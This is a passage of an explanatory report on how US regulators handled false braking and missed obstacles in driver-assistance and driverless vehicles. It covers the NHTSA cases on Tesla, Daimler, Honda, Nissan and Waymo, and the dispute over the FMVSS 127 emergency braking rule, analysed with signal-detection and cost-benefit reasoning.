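In the older Nissan case, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA in March 2019 over false braking in the 2017–18 Rogue. It complained that Nissan was treating a possible safety problem as a performance update. That August, Nissan expanded its repair programme through its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), which reprogrammed the radar and driver-assistance software to reduce false activations. NHTSA still opened an investigation, PE19010, two weeks later, partly to judge whether the remedy was good enough. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) records 843 complaints,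 14 crashes and 5 injuries, with the injuries limited to whiplash, bruising and the like. In February 2026, *NHTSA Defect Investigations for the 2019 Nissan Rogue*, a page on the consumer site CarComplaints.com, still listed the case as pending.

### Frequency and harm are separate

The table puts the five cases side by side. The rates are simple divisions of the published counts.

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 100 vehicles | Crashes | Crashes per 100 reports | Crashes per 100,000 vehicles |
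|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 0.14 | 24 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 3 million | 2,876 | 0.10 | 47 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Nissan Rogue | 553,860 | 843 | 0.15 | 14 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Tesla had about 27 times as many reports per vehicle as Daimler. Even using the lower count of 3,547 cars, Tesla had between three and four times as many. Yet NHTSA closed the Tesla case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and escalated the Daimler one.

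The total harm from false braking depends on the number of false activations and the average harm from each. The rule for setting the threshold uses only the average harm, C_FA, so many complaints are not enough to show that a system brakes too readily. A system with many false alarms may be close to the best balance if each false slowdown does little harm and some of the braking prevents crashes, while a system with few may still brake too readily if each one is likely to cause a crash.

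Trucks do not necessarily need much stronger evidence than cars before they brake, because a truck that fails to brake for stopped traffic also does far more damage than a car that fails to. If a truck's weight made both errors five times as harmful, the ratio between the two harms would stay the same, and so would the best threshold for braking.

### What could make a false stop more dangerous

Whether false braking causes a crash depends heavily on how much speed the vehicle loses. Suppose a driver is following at the same speed and copies whatever the vehicle ahead does, but t seconds later. If the vehicle ahead loses a speed of Δv, the gap between the two shrinks by

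$$\text{gap lost} = \Delta v \times t.$$

The table applies this to a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

| What the vehicle ahead does | Gap lost |
|---|---|
| Loses 5 mph, as in most false activations according to Daimler | 3 metres |
| Loses 10 to 20 mph, as in a typical Tesla complaint | 7 to 13 metres |
| Stops completely from 65 mph | 44 metres |

At 65 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 29 metres. That is enough for either of the slowdowns but not for the full stop, unless the following driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead. This fits NHTSA's finding that Tesla's slowdowns did not shrink the gap behind the car enough to lead to a collision. By Daimler's account, the usual truck event was milder than the usual Tesla one. Even if that is true, it is not very reassuring, because C_FA is an average over all false activations, and a small number of full stops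 could account for most of it.

A rear-end crash is much more violent for the people in the car behind when the vehicle that braked is a fully loaded tractor-trailer rather than another car. When a car runs into the back of another car of the same weight and the two move on together, its speed changes by about half the difference between their speeds. Such a truck can weigh about twenty times as much as a car, and a car that runs into it in the same way changes speed by about 95 percent of the difference.

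The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on the type of braking. Emergency braking is a last resort, so it has to be hard. Cruise control can respond to a possible obstacle earlier and more gently, so a well-designed one could reasonably have more false alarms than an emergency system. But a sudden loss of 20 mph is not gentle, and it is not known whether Tesla chose its threshold on that basis.

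Finally, Tesla's drivers could usually end the braking themselves, which lowers C_FA. They were catching false alarms, whereas the human operator in the Uber crash was meant to catch the system's misses. NHTSA has asked Daimler which actions by a truck driver override the emergency brakes, and whether the driver must fully release the accelerator before pressing it again. In an emergency, that extra movement could take up much of the time available. But if the override is too easy, a driver with a foot already on the accelerator could cancel braking for a real obstacle.

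The Honda and Nissan figures suggest that the type of braking and the type of vehicle both affect how often braking leads to a crash. Emergency braking in those cars led to a crash in 0.6 to 1.7 percent of reports, compared with none for Tesla's cruise control and 6.9 percent for the trucks.

The Tesla result is unlikely to be luck. If the Teslas had crashed at the same rate per vehicle as the CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA would have expected about 11 crashes. This comparison doesn't depend on how readily Tesla owners report minor events, though it assumes NHTSA would have heard about the crashes.

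The comparison between trucks and cars is weaker. A trucking company may report false braking that ends in a crash but not false braking that only slows the truck briefly. If trucking companies left out about three in four of the non-crash events that car owners would have reported, the true share of truck events that ended in a crash would be close to the CR-V's. Heavy trucks also drive much further than cars. The trucks had six times as many crashes per vehicle as the CR-Vs and Accords, but if each truck covered six times the distance, the number of crashes per mile would be about the same.

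### Tesla's switch to cameras and its software updates

In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. NHTSA found that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" this change, but this doesn't establish how much of the braking the change caused. A link is plausible, because losing the radar could have lowered d' by making shadows harder to tell from obstacles.

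The obvious test would be to compare complaint rates for otherwise similar cars with and without radar, but the closing report doesn't give those rates. The timing is also an imperfect match, because complaints to NHTSA began rising in November 2021, some months after the switch. News coverage and a Tesla recall around that time may have prompted some of the complaints.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected deceleration. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. The updates probably helped, but the report does not separate their effect from the effects of later software, fading publicity or owners getting used to the problem and no longer reporting it.

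People outside Tesla also don't know whether the fall meant that the cars detected fewer real objects. The bell-curve model shows how much the possibilities differ. Suppose a system starts with a d' of 4 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which gives a hit rate of about 95 percent. Its designers want to reduce false alarms to 0.1 percent.

| How the designers reduce false alarms | d' | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
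|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.0 | 1% | 95% |
| Raise the threshold | 4.0 | 0.1% | 82% |
| Improve the evidence as well | 4.8 | 0.1% | 95% |

Drivers would notice the same tenfold improvement either way, but with only a higher threshold, the system would miss 18 of every 100 obstacles instead of 5. These numbers are invented for illustration, and Tesla's separate emergency braking might still catch some of the obstacles that cruise control missed. But a fall in complaints about false braking is consistent with either outcome. NHTSA examined limitations of the camera-only system in a separate investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility, but this does not show that the 2022 updates made those limitations worse.

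### The limits of complaint data

All these comparisons rest on voluntary reports, and people's reasons for reporting vary. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022. NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with the recall, the opening of its own investigation and media coverage, so opening an investigation can itself increase the number of complaints. Drivers may also never file a complaint if their dealer tells them the braking is normal, as many Honda owners said theirs did.

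NHTSA's public complaint database also contains only a small part of what manufacturers know. Only 32 of the 347 Daimler reports included a complaint to NHTSA, and those complaints accounted for three of the 24 crashes.

Even a complete list of false activations would not give the false alarm rate or the precision, because the reports don't include the miles driven or the number of correct activations. They also leave out crashes that the systems prevented, since a driver whose truck brakes in time to avoid hitting a queue of traffic has little reason to complain to a regulator. The braking systems involved in the 24 truck crashes could have prevented hundreds of others, or very few.

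NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) sought some of the missing data, namely Honda's false positive rate and ROC curve, and the speed and braking force recorded in individual incidents. But American Honda put the incident data in files marked confidential, so outsiders cannot use it to check the rates or estimate how much harm a typical false stop does.

This uncertainty limits what can be concluded from the closing of the Tesla investigation. NHTSA stated that closing it "does not constitute a finding" that no safety defect exists, and it kept the right to act later. The agency had found little demonstrated harm from the false braking reported to it. It published no estimate of how often the cars braked correctly or how many real obstacles they failed to brake for.

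## Investigations and recalls over missed or misjudged objects: Waymo and Tesla

US regulators also hold records of the opposite error, in which a vehicle fails to avoid a real hazard. The most detailed records concern Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a recall report with NHTSA that describes the defect and the remedy. A Waymo recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed on every car before filing the report.

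### Three failures that look like a miss

At least three different failures can lead to a collision with a real object, so a collision does not show that the system failed to detect the object.

| Failure | What happens | Would a lower detection threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | The sensors and software produce no usable evidence of the object | No |
| Detection below the threshold | There is some evidence, but too little to trigger a response | Yes, at the price of more false alarms |
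| Wrong consequence | The system detects the object but responds wrongly, for example because it treats the object as harmless | No |

When there is no evidence of an object, the probability p that it is present stays at the base rate. A threshold low enough to detect the object would make the car stop everywhere.

The cost rule shows why a wrong consequence is a different problem. Suppose that stopping or steering away costs S whether or not the object is real, and that hitting the object does damage D. Avoiding it is worthwhile when p × D is greater than S, or

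$$p > \frac{S}{D}.$$

If hitting a solid pole is 50 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop once the probability that a pole is there reaches 2 percent. Hitting a plastic bag does less harm than stopping, so the ratio of the harm from stopping to the damage from hitting the object (S/D) is greater than 1, and the car should drive on even when the bag is certainly there. Software that gives a pole the damage value of a bag will drive into the pole at any level of confidence, so the remedy is to correct D.

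### The utility pole: detected but scored as low damage

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
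- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The system must have detected the pole, because it gave the pole a damage score. Waymo does not define this score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, like D above. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects such as leaves.

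In effect, the software underestimated the damage that hitting the pole would cause. The error may still have begun in perception, since that part of the system assigned the score and Waymo did not report the cause. The software may have mistaken the pole for something soft, such as a bush, which better classification would fix. It may instead have recognised the pole but scored poles too low, which would be fixed by changing the score.

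The other conditions help explain how the error could go unnoticed. The affected software and maps dated back as far as March 2022, and in that time the cars would have avoided many poles for unrelated reasons, such as a mapped kerb or a parked car beside the pole. Their record of not hitting poles was therefore weak evidence that the software weighted poles correctly.

Waymo updated the software on every car by 3 June and the maps by 6 June. According to The Robot Report, the software update corrected the low damage score. The new maps added hard road edges near poles. These edges should keep a car away from a pole even if the score is wrong, but only where the mapmakers know about the pole.

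### Gates and chains: a mixture of failures

NHTSA had opened an investigation of Waymo (PE24016) eight days before the pole crash. It cited collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, among other incidents. NHTSA said several of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects" (quoted in The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

A year later, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had asked about seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more between February and December 2024.

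Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. That wording could cover all three failures, and Waymo does not say how many collisions each caused. A chain across a driveway fills few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, so weak evidence is a likely explanation for collisions with chains. A lower threshold might catch more chains, but the car would also stop for more hanging cables and shadows. A closed gate is much easier to detect, so a wrong response is a more likely explanation for collisions with gates.

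In at least one later collision, the car hit an object it had already detected. In July 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a parking lot, then moved forward and hit it at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a republished copy of the official record. A lower threshold for the first detection would not have prevented the collision, because the car had detected the arm well enough to stop for it. It may then have lost track of the arm or wrongly decided that the way was clear.

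That collision came about seven months after the recall's remedy had reached the whole fleet. Waymo released the final version of the software on 7 November 2024 and finished installing it on 26 December. The company said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. It published no before-and-after collision rates and no count of needless stops, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software judges obstacles more accurately or produces more false alarms.

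NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls. By then the agency had 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* on CarComplaints.com.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can leave almost no usable detail in their images. Tesla therefore added a second detector, the degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the images are too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it works.

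The agency opened the case, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another involved a reported injury. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

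In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognise the poor visibility, did not alert the driver until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and its visibility detector did not warn the driver in time.

If FSD never detected the vehicle because glare had wiped out the image, a lower detection threshold would probably not have helped. Taylor and colleagues found the same limit in their night tests, where some objects received no usable score. If FSD detected the vehicle and then lost it, a lower threshold for continuing to track it might have helped.

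A lower threshold is more promising for the degradation detector. It would warn drivers earlier and more often, including on many evenings when FSD could have handled the sun. But a needless warning does far less harm than needless hard braking, so weighing the harm of each error supports warning on weaker evidence, at least until drivers begin to ignore the warnings.

A warning's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A warning one second before impact is no use to a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond, even though it counts as a correct detection in a simple tally.

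Tesla also made the warning less noticeable. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A driver who is looking away can easily miss a silent message, so the system could detect the problem correctly and still fail to get the driver's attention. A lower threshold would not fix this, because the fault is in what the system does after it detects the problem. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change, but has not said whether the change contributed to any of the nine crashes.

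NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such claims will probably watch the road less closely in fog, which would raise q, the share of the system's misses that the human fails to catch.

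Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost a year later, it still did not know which cars had the technique.

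In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the degradation detector's thresholds and its counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses. It also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. The public has had no answer to that last question since reports of Tesla's false braking fell. Another request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

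Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The agency will examine six more incidents that may be related, according to Teslarati. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to still be open, and Tesla has not issued a recall over it.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo issued at least four recalls in 2026 over hazards that its cars missed or misjudged. The first two involved flooded roads (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction zones (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describe the two from November.

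| Recall and month of report | Vehicles | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | An empty car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on | Restrictions where and when such flooding is likely; no final remedy when Waymo filed the report |
| Construction zones, July | 3,871 | Cars passed ramp closure signs in six events in Phoenix; seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Better recognition, new priorities between hazards, lower speed in possible construction zones |
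| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November | No freeway driving for now; final remedy in development |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | A car followed an officer's directions, something then hid the officer for a time, and a collision followed | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The flood case is the clearest example of a wrong response to a detected hazard, because Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross. A lower threshold for stopping might have helped if the car slowed down because of uncertainty about the depth, but a lower threshold for detecting water would not have. Waymo does not report the level of uncertainty.

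The construction-zone recall involved more than one failure. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. In the Bay Area, they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. As part of the remedy, the cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which amounts to a lower threshold for a mild response.

All the cars had the remedy by 29 June, but it did not prevent the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Judging whether such incidents became rarer would require the number of freeway miles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways because of the danger to construction workers. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

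An earlier recall shows that a response can be hard to correct even when detection works. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

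### Why misses are harder to count than false braking

A driver feels every false stop, but has little to complain about when the system misses an object and no crash follows. If the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle and the driver brakes in time, the driver may never learn that the system missed it. If the missed object lies just outside the car's path, nothing happens.

NHTSA counted 25,900 reports of false braking in Teslas, but its investigation of Tesla crashes in low visibility rests on nine crashes. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for that investigation, which has been upgraded. By contrast, drivers can usually see when their car breaks a traffic law, and the agency had 44 owner complaints when it opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification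 Numbers* (2025).

A crash count is a poor guide to how many objects a system missed. Nine crashes imply about 90 misses if one miss in ten ends in a crash, but about 9,000 if one in a thousand does. That fraction falls when drivers watch the road more closely, so crashes can become rarer even if the system misses as many objects as before.

Manufacturers have trouble counting misses too. Software can log each time it brakes, but it makes no entry for an object it never detected. Engineers need other evidence to find the miss, such as a driver's sudden braking or a later review of the video. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying even crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

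Reports can also arrive late. Tesla did not report the fatal low-visibility crash of 28 November 2023 under NHTSA's standing order on automated-driving crashes until 27 June 2024. NHTSA opened an audit of how promptly Tesla files such reports (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

Waymo's collision counts are probably more complete, because the company owns all its cars and no driver can prevent a collision at the last moment. But its count of 16 collisions with gates and chains omits barriers that a car failed to detect but happened not to hit.

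A manufacturer that adjusts its software in response to reports will hear about false braking thousands of times and about misses only occasionally, so it may keep raising the threshold after the additional misses have become too harmful. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow the agency to calculate crashes per mile but not the hit rate. Measuring the hit rate requires knowing about every obstacle in advance, as testers do when they place the obstacles themselves.

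## The US automatic braking rule: how a regulator weighed false braking against collisions

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks in the United States. It also sets out how well the braking must work, based on tests in which the testers place the obstacles themselves. Congress ordered such a rule in 2021, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) put it into effect. The rule covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it does not apply to heavy trucks such as Daimler's. NHTSA had to decide how much false braking to risk to reduce collisions, and carmakers disputed its decision.

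### What a car must do to pass

Most of the tests concern missed obstacles. The current text of eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a test car to drive towards a dummy vehicle or pedestrian without touching it. The dummy vehicle may be stopped, moving slowly or braking. The car must avoid a stopped vehicle at any speed from 6 to 50 mph without help from a driver. In other runs, at 43 to 62 mph, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the collision warning, and the car must add whatever braking is needed.

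Only two tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roadworks, and in the other it drives between parked cars. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

| | Missed obstacle | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests | Stopped, slower and braking vehicles; adult and child pedestrians | A steel plate; a gap between parked cars |
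| To pass | No contact in any run | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Beyond the tests | Braking must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians | No set requirement |

The law therefore treats missed objects more strictly than false braking. A car that touches the dummy in a single valid test run violates a federal standard, and its maker normally has to recall it even if no one has been hurt. Braking hard for a shadow on a highway violates no standard, so to force a recall NHTSA would have to investigate and show that the braking poses an unreasonable risk.

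The 0.25 g limit is also fairly generous. It caps how hard a car can brake but not for how long, so a car that braked at 0.24 g for three seconds would lose about 16 mph and still pass. Typical Tesla complaints describe losses of speed in that range. Some generosity makes sense because mild braking rarely causes a crash, but a driver would notice losing 16 mph for no reason.

The tests exclude several situations in which real systems have failed. The test car may not pass under a bridge or an overhead sign, both of which truck drivers named as triggers of false braking. Testers may not run the tests in fog or towards a low sun, and NHTSA is investigating Tesla's missed hazards in such conditions. These limits make the results repeatable, but passing is little evidence that a system avoids either error in the excluded situations.

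The imbalance arises partly because false braking is harder to test. Testers can stage an imminent collision whenever they like, but a car may brake falsely only once in thousands of miles, at a spot nobody would have predicted. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car does so less than once in 10,000 miles, they would have to drive it about 30,000 miles without a false activation. NHTSA (2024), replying to the carmakers that November, conceded that its two tests were not comprehensive. It had chosen them because it believed they were the most common situations and known engineering problems.

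### The carmakers' objection

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, petitioned the agency to reconsider. They argued that a car required to avoid all contact at high speed must brake earlier, on less certain evidence, so it will brake falsely more often.

The physics supports the first half of this. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v, and stops just short of an obstacle, has to start when the time left before impact is

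$$t = \frac{v}{2a}.$$

At 0.9 g, the peak braking the Alliance assumed in its simulations, t is about 0.6 seconds from 25 mph and 1.3 seconds from 50 mph. In that additional time, the driver ahead may turn off or the pedestrian may stop at the kerb. Toyota said that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians who change their path. In signal detection terms, d' is lower when the car must decide.

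Second, the Alliance expected automatic braking to cause rear-end crashes. In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars, and the Alliance calculated that a narrow car would have 0.35 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and begin braking. A human driver following the car could not react that fast. The Alliance said that NHTSA "should have attempted to quantify this risk" and should have explained why it was acceptable.

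The same calculation exposed a mistake in the rule. If every tolerance had been at its permitted limit, the car would have had only 0.15 seconds. NHTSA checked the figures, agreed that the test was harsher than it had intended, and changed the positions of the parked cars.

Carmakers also wanted an allowance for bad runs, for example a pass for avoiding contact in five runs out of seven. Such an allowance has a large effect on the threshold. The table uses the bell-curve model from earlier, with invented sensitivities, to show how reliable a car must be to have a 95 percent chance of passing seven runs.

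| Requirement | d' | Hit rate needed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid contact in 5 of 7 runs | 4.0 | 87% | 0.2% |
| Avoid contact in all 7, same evidence | 4.0 | 99.3% | 5.9% |
| Avoid contact in all 7, better evidence | 5.3 | 99.3% | 0.2% |

The stricter requirement raises the false alarm rate about thirtyfold if the sensors and software stay the same, but not at all if they provide good enough evidence. These figures are only illustrative, because real test runs also vary for reasons unrelated to detection, such as brake and tyre temperature. But most of the argument between the carmakers and NHTSA was about whether the industry would face the higher false alarm rate (second row) or improve its evidence enough to avoid it (third row).

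### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA expected the outcome in the third row. As evidence, it cited a car that avoided contact in all but three runs of its 2023 tests. Those three runs were all of one type, and in them the car hit the vehicle ahead at about 3 mph or less. The car cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The agency also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 43 mph in every run rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in the 2024 model year.

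The regulator called the carmakers' predictions about false braking "largely speculative". It wrote that they had offered no evidence that false braking would become more frequent, only a simulation of what might happen if it did. It also argued that a following driver who kept the legal distance would not hit the braking car, and that the car behind would increasingly be able to brake automatically, since half of all cars would have compliant braking by the sixth year. It added that the rule did not stop carmakers from releasing the brakes once the danger had passed, or from suppressing automatic braking when the driver steered sharply or pressed the accelerator.

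These are reasonable points, but the agency's evidence did not fully support its claim that well-designed systems would not produce false positives. Any useful threshold will produce some as long as real hazards and harmless objects can give similar sensor readings, and NHTSA acknowledged that false positives happen in current cars.

NHTSA also had no measured rate of false braking. Because it lacked data, its economic analysis assumed that cars would brake falsely as often under the rule as they already did, so false braking did not affect the result. Carmakers were poorly placed to complain about the lack of data, since they hold most of the records. Volkswagen gave the agency data from more than 12 million trips in Europe on how often drivers switched automatic braking off, but apparently no comparable figures on how often the cars braked falsely.

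It would have helped a great deal to know how often the best car in the 2023 tests brakes falsely on ordinary roads. NHTSA's assumption is probably sound if that car does so no more often than the average car, but a far higher rate would support the carmakers' argument.

### How much false braking would cancel the benefits?

NHTSA's main defence was that the benefits were so large that the uncertainty hardly mattered. It estimated them at 17 to 21 times the costs. Call the benefits B, the costs C and their ratio r, and let H be the harm from any additional false braking. The rule is still worth having as long as B − H is greater than C, or

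$$\frac{H}{B} < 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

False braking would have to cancel 94 percent of the benefits at a ratio of 17, or 95 percent at a ratio of 21, before the rule did more harm than good. If NHTSA had overstated the benefits by a factor of two, the limit would still be 88 to 90 percent.

This is strong evidence that the rule is better than no rule, but much weaker evidence that it sets the right level of strictness. If additional false braking cancelled 30 percent of the benefits, the remainder would still be 12 to 15 times the costs, so the rule would easily pass a cost-benefit test. But a slightly more lenient rule that gave up 5 percent of the benefits and avoided that false braking would be far better. To choose between them, a regulator has to compare the benefits and costs of each increase in strictness, and the missing rate of false braking matters a lot to that comparison.

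The benefits are also projections from track tests. NHTSA assumed that cars would perform like the average of those it had tested without the rule, and like the best of them with it, then used injury statistics to estimate the difference in harm. Systems may do worse on real roads than on a dry, uncluttered track. But the agency also listed benefits it could not count, such as fewer collisions with animals and less traffic congestion, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

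The calculation does not include drivers' acceptance of automatic braking. FMVSS 127 forbids an off switch for the system, with exceptions for police vehicles and for modes such as towing. The ban protects the rule's benefits, because a system that is switched off cannot prevent collisions. It also leaves people who find their car's braking frightening with no simple way to stop it, and the Alliance mentioned roads where the infrastructure triggers false braking.

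Volkswagen's European data suggest that few drivers want a switch to turn off automatic braking. Among more than 30,000 cars, only 0.2 percent had the system turned off more than ten times, and it was off for fewer than 0.005 percent of trips. Volkswagen used this to argue that a switch would do little harm. The same figures suggest that false braking did not bother these drivers much, which weakens the industry's warnings about public acceptance. But those cars met a European standard, and NHTSA doubted that American drivers would behave the same way.

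### The low-speed alternative

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed that a car should still pass if it touched the dummy at no more than 10 km/h, or about 6 mph. This is the one alternative for which NHTSA gave a detailed estimate in its reply. For pedestrians, it calculated that allowing such contact would lead each year to

- 2,192 additional minor injuries
- 31 moderate injuries
- 3 serious injuries
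- 1 death.

It valued the loss at $179.1 million a year, or 4.9 percent of the benefits of automatic braking for pedestrians. It also expected some loss for collisions between vehicles, but could not estimate it as precisely.

The pedestrian figure is probably too high. For pedestrians walking along the road, the calculation assumes that every collision the strict rule would have prevented becomes a low-speed contact under the lenient one, but a car built to the lenient rule would still often stop in time. Raising the limit to 10 mph lost only another 0.7 percent, so almost all of the loss comes from the risk that NHTSA assigned to impacts at 0 to 5 mph, where it put the chance of a minor injury at 75 percent.

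Even so, NHTSA was probably right to refuse, because the concession would have done very little to reduce false braking. At 0.9 g, a car needs about 0.44 metres to slow from 10 km/h to a stop, so a car that was allowed to hit the dummy at 10 km/h could start braking only 0.44 metres later. At 50 mph, that is a delay of 0.02 seconds, which is too short to collect much more sensor data on a doubtful object.

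The concession would also have given carmakers little protection against variable test results. The Alliance said that changes in the weather and surroundings can alter the stopping distance on a given track by 2.5 to 3 metres. The concession would have covered about a sixth of that.

Lower test speeds, which the Alliance also requested, would have made more difference. A car that has to stop from 40 mph instead of 50 can wait about a quarter of a second longer before braking. But the tests would then have given less assurance about faster, more dangerous collisions.

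Besides citing the figures, NHTSA justified its refusal by writing that hitting a person with a vehicle is unacceptable at any speed. The agency did not apply this principle literally, which would have meant accepting any amount of false braking to prevent even a touch at walking pace. The rule does not require automatic braking to work below 10 km/h, partly because current systems perform poorly at those speeds and drivers have more time to stop by themselves.

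### Leaving the rest to recalls

For false braking outside the two tests, NHTSA planned to rely on its power to investigate defects and order recalls. The Alliance called this neither sufficient nor fair. It argued that if the rule pushed carmakers to make their systems more sensitive, false braking was a side effect of the rule, and the agency should fix the rule. It compared the problem to early airbags, which inflated hard enough to injure people. NHTSA dealt with that problem by changing the standard.

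NHTSA rejected the comparison with early airbags because they could not meet the standard of their time without inflating forcefully, whereas nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake unnecessarily. It suggested that a better parallel was the airbag inflators that ruptured and threw out debris, because those were engineering failures. "A manufacturer's good intention is not a defense to a recall," it wrote. It added that false braking is so varied that case-by-case investigation suits it better than a fixed test, and that carmakers had already recalled cars over it.

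The Alliance and NHTSA were describing different ways to comply. If a carmaker meets the standard by lowering the threshold for braking, false braking increases as a direct result, much as the Alliance said. NHTSA's view fits a carmaker that avoids this increase by using better sensors and software. The rule lets carmakers choose either method, and the second usually costs more.

The agency's investigations do not support its claim that the defect process has been "effective and workable". The Tesla case took more than four years, the Honda and Nissan cases still appear unresolved, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime. A slow process may be tolerable for occasional mild braking, but it is a poor safeguard if a new standard makes false braking more common across the fleet all at once.

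It also affects how carmakers will set their thresholds. A carmaker is almost certain to be penalized if its car makes contact in a track test, but might be penalized only years later for false braking on the road. A company that cannot improve its sensors in time therefore has good reason to make its cars brake too readily. Customer complaints mostly concern false braking, which gives carmakers a reason to make their cars brake less readily. Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger.

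### The proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned a federal appeals court on 17 January to review the rule, and the court has reportedly put the case on hold. Meanwhile, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the amendments the agency had made in response to the carmakers.

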